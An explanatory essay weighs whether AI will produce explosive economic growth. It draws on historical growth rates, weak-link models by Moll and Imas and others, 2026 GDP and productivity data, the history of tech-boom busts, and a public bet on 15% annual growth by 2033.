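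A single good year is also much less surprising than a lasting change. Before industrialization, a good year often just made up for a bad one. Nobody had seen income grow 1% a year for 63 years, which would nearly double it. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all had an excellent reason to dismiss the possibility of prolonged growth, even as it was beginning around them. They thought that land, which supplied nearly all food, fuel and raw materials, would run short. The limit was real, but people found a way around it by using coal to replace much of the fuel that had come from land.

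The estimate also depends on the end date, because growth in the leading economies went on to reach about 2% a year. Treating the whole rise from 0.07% to 2% as one acceleration, and scaling it as Clancy's result implies, gives growth of about 3.6% a year today. That is still far below 20%, and the British acceleration took about two centuries. Rinehart (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think*, adds that Britain's total GDP grew only 2.3% a year at its fastest, about the same as the US average of 2.2% from 2000 to 2025.

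In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Clancy, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu argued that accelerations of this size are something of a historical norm, and noted that countries catching up with richer ones have often grown by more than 10% a year. That is useful evidence that an economy can build factories, roads and housing that fast. But those countries could copy existing technology, while a leading economy has to invent new technology. Catch-up growth is a good precedent only if AI produces inventions faster than companies can put them to use.

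### Why an explosion in abilities might not reach GDP

Economists can expect rapid progress in AI and still doubt that it will cause explosive growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening and will continue. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a much more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a large departure from the historical rate of 2%.

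Moll and Imas advise forecasters to first estimate how much richer people will be in 15 years, then convert that estimate into a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows 4.7% a year, and one that grows 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They think most people would give lower forecasts if they started this way.

They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine adds less than the one before, because there are only so many workers to run it. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, this limit disappears, and in the simplest model:

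growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Capital means machines, buildings and software, and depreciation is the share of it that wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Suppose the economy invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital a year. If each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, growth is about 3%. If each dollar produces a dollar, growth is 20%. But if the capital is chips that last only four years, depreciation is 25%, and there is no growth even when each dollar of capital produces a dollar of output. So even full automation leads to explosive growth only if the machines are cheap and productive enough.

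Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Someone buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology itself improve explosively.

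The assumption about spending is the least intuitive. GDP growth is roughly the sum of each industry's growth multiplied by its share of spending. An industry that grows 50% a year and has 20% of spending adds 10 points to GDP growth. If its prices fall so far that its share drops to 5%, the same 50% adds only 2.5 points. People would then spend most of their money on things AI had not made cheap, such as scarce land or care from another person.

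Listing five conditions can also make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each had an 80% chance and all were independent, there would be a 33% chance that all five hold, and at 60% each the chance would fall to 8%. But the conditions are related, since fast automation would give companies a reason to invest. One condition, faster research, may also be unnecessary. In some growth models, output explodes without it because companies can make AI workers as fast as they can build computers.

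### Weak links and the speed of automation

Economists call the work that AI can't do, or can't do yet, the "weak links" of the economy. Suppose people need every kind of work in fixed proportions, AI does some of it for free, and the workers it frees move to the remaining work. If AI automates half of all work, twice as many people can do the other half, so output at most doubles.

| Share of all work automated | Largest rise in output | Growth added if it takes 15 years |
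|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4× | 2.4% a year |
| 50% | 2× | 4.7% a year |
| 90% | 10× | 16.6% a year |

Adding the top row to the usual 2% growth gives a little over 4%, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. Double-digit growth requires AI to take over most of the economy within 15 years.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a detailed model of this kind from the US record of automation. They estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers, so the economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their results that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Coey attributes much of the dispute to how seriously each side takes the weak links. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists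 agree on AI?* (2026), the model's growth rate passes 20% a year and keeps rising under some assumptions but stays ordinary under others.

Other modelers get explosive growth much sooner. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* finds that growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, and 30% a year when it has automated 50–70%. These results are consistent with the table, which shows how far output can rise in total, because growth in a given year depends on how fast automation is advancing. With fixed proportions and 30% of work already automated, 20% growth requires AI to take over about another 12% of all work in a single year. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how fast automation will advance.

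Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark presented a forecast of fast growth at the October 2026 annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank. According to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), US output in an internal company model rises by almost 50% by 2030 under certain conditions, from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion. That is about 10% a year for four years. Under the table's assumptions, AI would have to take over more than a quarter of all work by then. Clark said the forecast assumes continued technical progress and would require new industries. Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's published model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the published version of the speech, states that the early stages of the "singularity" have evidently begun.

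FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) blames skepticism about AI on "exponential blindness", the tendency to underestimate steady exponential growth. That is a fair criticism of many past forecasts of AI's abilities, but it doesn't refute Moll and Imas, who expect those abilities to keep growing.

A better reply to the weak-link models starts from the Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from substitution*, a post on LessWrong, treats it as a time when economies found substitutes for land, and discusses whether AI will do the same for labor. Smith and Ricardo were right that land limited growth in their day, but it stopped being the weak link once economies found substitutes. That took generations. If AI finds substitutes for laboratory work, construction and human care within a decade, the weak-link models will be too pessimistic about growth.

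Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI will be transformative but expect people and organizations to set the pace. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They criticize people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles. They also criticize people who treat the obstacles as permanent, because regulators could redesign trials. Since the delay depends partly on policy, past delays are an uncertain guide for forecasters.

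### Growth figures up to late 2026

By the government's revised estimate, US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about twice the average since 2000. Quarterly growth is noisy, and investment in AI helped push the figure up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, an ordinary rate.

Companies' spending on AI raises GDP before the technology makes anyone more productive, because building a data center counts as output. In November 2026 the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The gain was small because most of the money is spent on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, he put the gain at about 0.6%. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large." The IMF's spokesperson, quoted in IANS's *AI boom gives global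 growth lift* in September, likewise described AI's near-term effect as a "positive demand shock."

These figures are evidence against forecasts of an immediate surge, but they barely help in choosing between the two sides' forecasts for the 2030s. Suppose someone who expects explosive growth by 2035 would have given ordinary productivity growth in 2026 a 70% chance, and a skeptic would have given it 95%. The likelihood ratio in favor of the skeptic is about 1.4, which is very weak evidence.

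The AI investment boom has a separate reference class: past technology booms that needed a large physical buildout. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 such booms (Warren and Gildea 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). About three in four ended in a bust, including those in British bicycle making in the 1890s and US nuclear power in the 1970s. In the busts, share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

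AI resembles the past busts in that investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outside money, much of it debt, pays for the construction. But in past busts, companies had built ahead of paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. Revenue would have to grow 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to build over the next two years. AI companies as a group have recently grown faster than that, though OpenAI's growth stalled in the autumn.

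A forecaster could start with the record that three in four booms ended in a bust, then adjust for the strong revenue. If, for example, revenue this strong were three times as likely in booms without a bust as in booms with one, the odds of a bust would fall from 3 to 1 to even. Warren and Gildea don't give that ratio, and finding it would require counting the booms with healthy revenue in both groups.

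A bust would be weak evidence about long-run growth. Share prices can fall by half because investors overpaid for a technology that still goes on to change the economy, as happened with many internet companies after 2000. But a bust would probably slow AI down, because companies that can't borrow build fewer data centers, and it would reverse much of the present boost to demand. A forecaster can therefore expect a bust and still give some chance to explosive growth later.

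### Can anyone test the claim that AI is different?

Skeptics object that "AI is different" can explain away any evidence. If someone points out that electricity never pushed growth above 2%, a believer can answer that electricity wasn't intelligent. If someone names an obstacle, the believer can answer that an intelligent enough system would find a way around it. The believer can also dismiss current AI's modest effects because the claim is about a future system. If no observation could change the belief, it isn't a forecast and can't justify ignoring a base rate.

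Skeptics can also explain away every surprise by saying that the hard part is still to come. Debate has not brought forecasters on the two sides closer together. In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, according to Asterisk, the median superforecaster first gave a 5% probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the median AI expert gave 25%. After they read each other's arguments, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed each spent 20 to 80 hours on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

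Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are weak, so people reasonably stay near their priors. Moving a superforecaster from 2.5% (odds of 1 to 39) to the experts' 25% (1 to 3) would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 13. An economic model provides much weaker evidence than that when its conclusion depends on assumptions nobody can yet check.

The claim can be tested once it includes a mechanism. The most important one is that AI can do the research that improves AI, whereas electricity and computers could never improve themselves without people. Suppose AI does all of this research at a pace set by its own ability, and each doubling of accumulated research improves its ability by r doublings. Each doubling of research then takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, it takes 13% less time, and progress keeps speeding up. If r is 0.8, it takes 15% more, and progress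 slows. AI doing all its own research would therefore lead to an explosion only if r is above 1, and researchers can try to measure r.

So far the evidence is mixed. METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent speed-up supports the claim. But when Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research by themselves, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers the agents wrote. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers, where progress is fast, and on open-ended ones. AI has already solved famous mathematics problems, where mathematicians can check the proofs, but it is much harder to check whether a research direction is worth a month of computing time.

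Even if r is well above 1, the feedback applies only to AI. Companies would still have to build the power plants, run the clinical trials and persuade customers to change how they work. Evidence about AI research should therefore shift a forecast of AI's abilities more than a forecast of GDP.

### What would change each side's mind

Forecasters on both sides could agree now on what they would accept as evidence. The thresholds below are suggestions, chosen so that the two sides would expect different results.

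| Observation | View it counts against |
|---|---|
| US productivity grows by 4% a year or more for five years | AI is an ordinary invention that leaves growth near 2% |
| AI takes over half of office work within ten years while growth stays below 3% | Fast automation leads quickly to explosive growth |
| GDP per person rises by more than 10% in a year without a recession before it | Weak links will hold growth to 4–5% until about 2040 |
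| AI does most AI research, and each new gain in ability takes longer than the last | AI research will feed on itself and keep speeding up |

Five years of 3% growth would be weaker evidence, because computing produced about that. Long-term interest rates may give an earlier signal than GDP. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so a widespread belief in explosive growth should push up inflation-adjusted rates. Government borrowing can also raise rates, so the signal would be ambiguous without other evidence.

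GDP may also fail to reflect a real change. Trammell, an economist, argues that future GDP growth and future prosperity are less connected than many people realize. If AI cured most diseases at almost no cost, people would be far better off, but spending on medicine might fall. Someone who expects AI to transform daily life should say whether they also expect it to raise measured GDP, since only the GDP claim is easy to check.

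In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and a partner that US GDP per person will rise at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. At these odds, the bet favors MacAskill's side only if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so it separates people who think the chance is well above that from people who think it is well below. Moll would win even if growth reached 8%, nearly twice the baseline Moll and Imas proposed.
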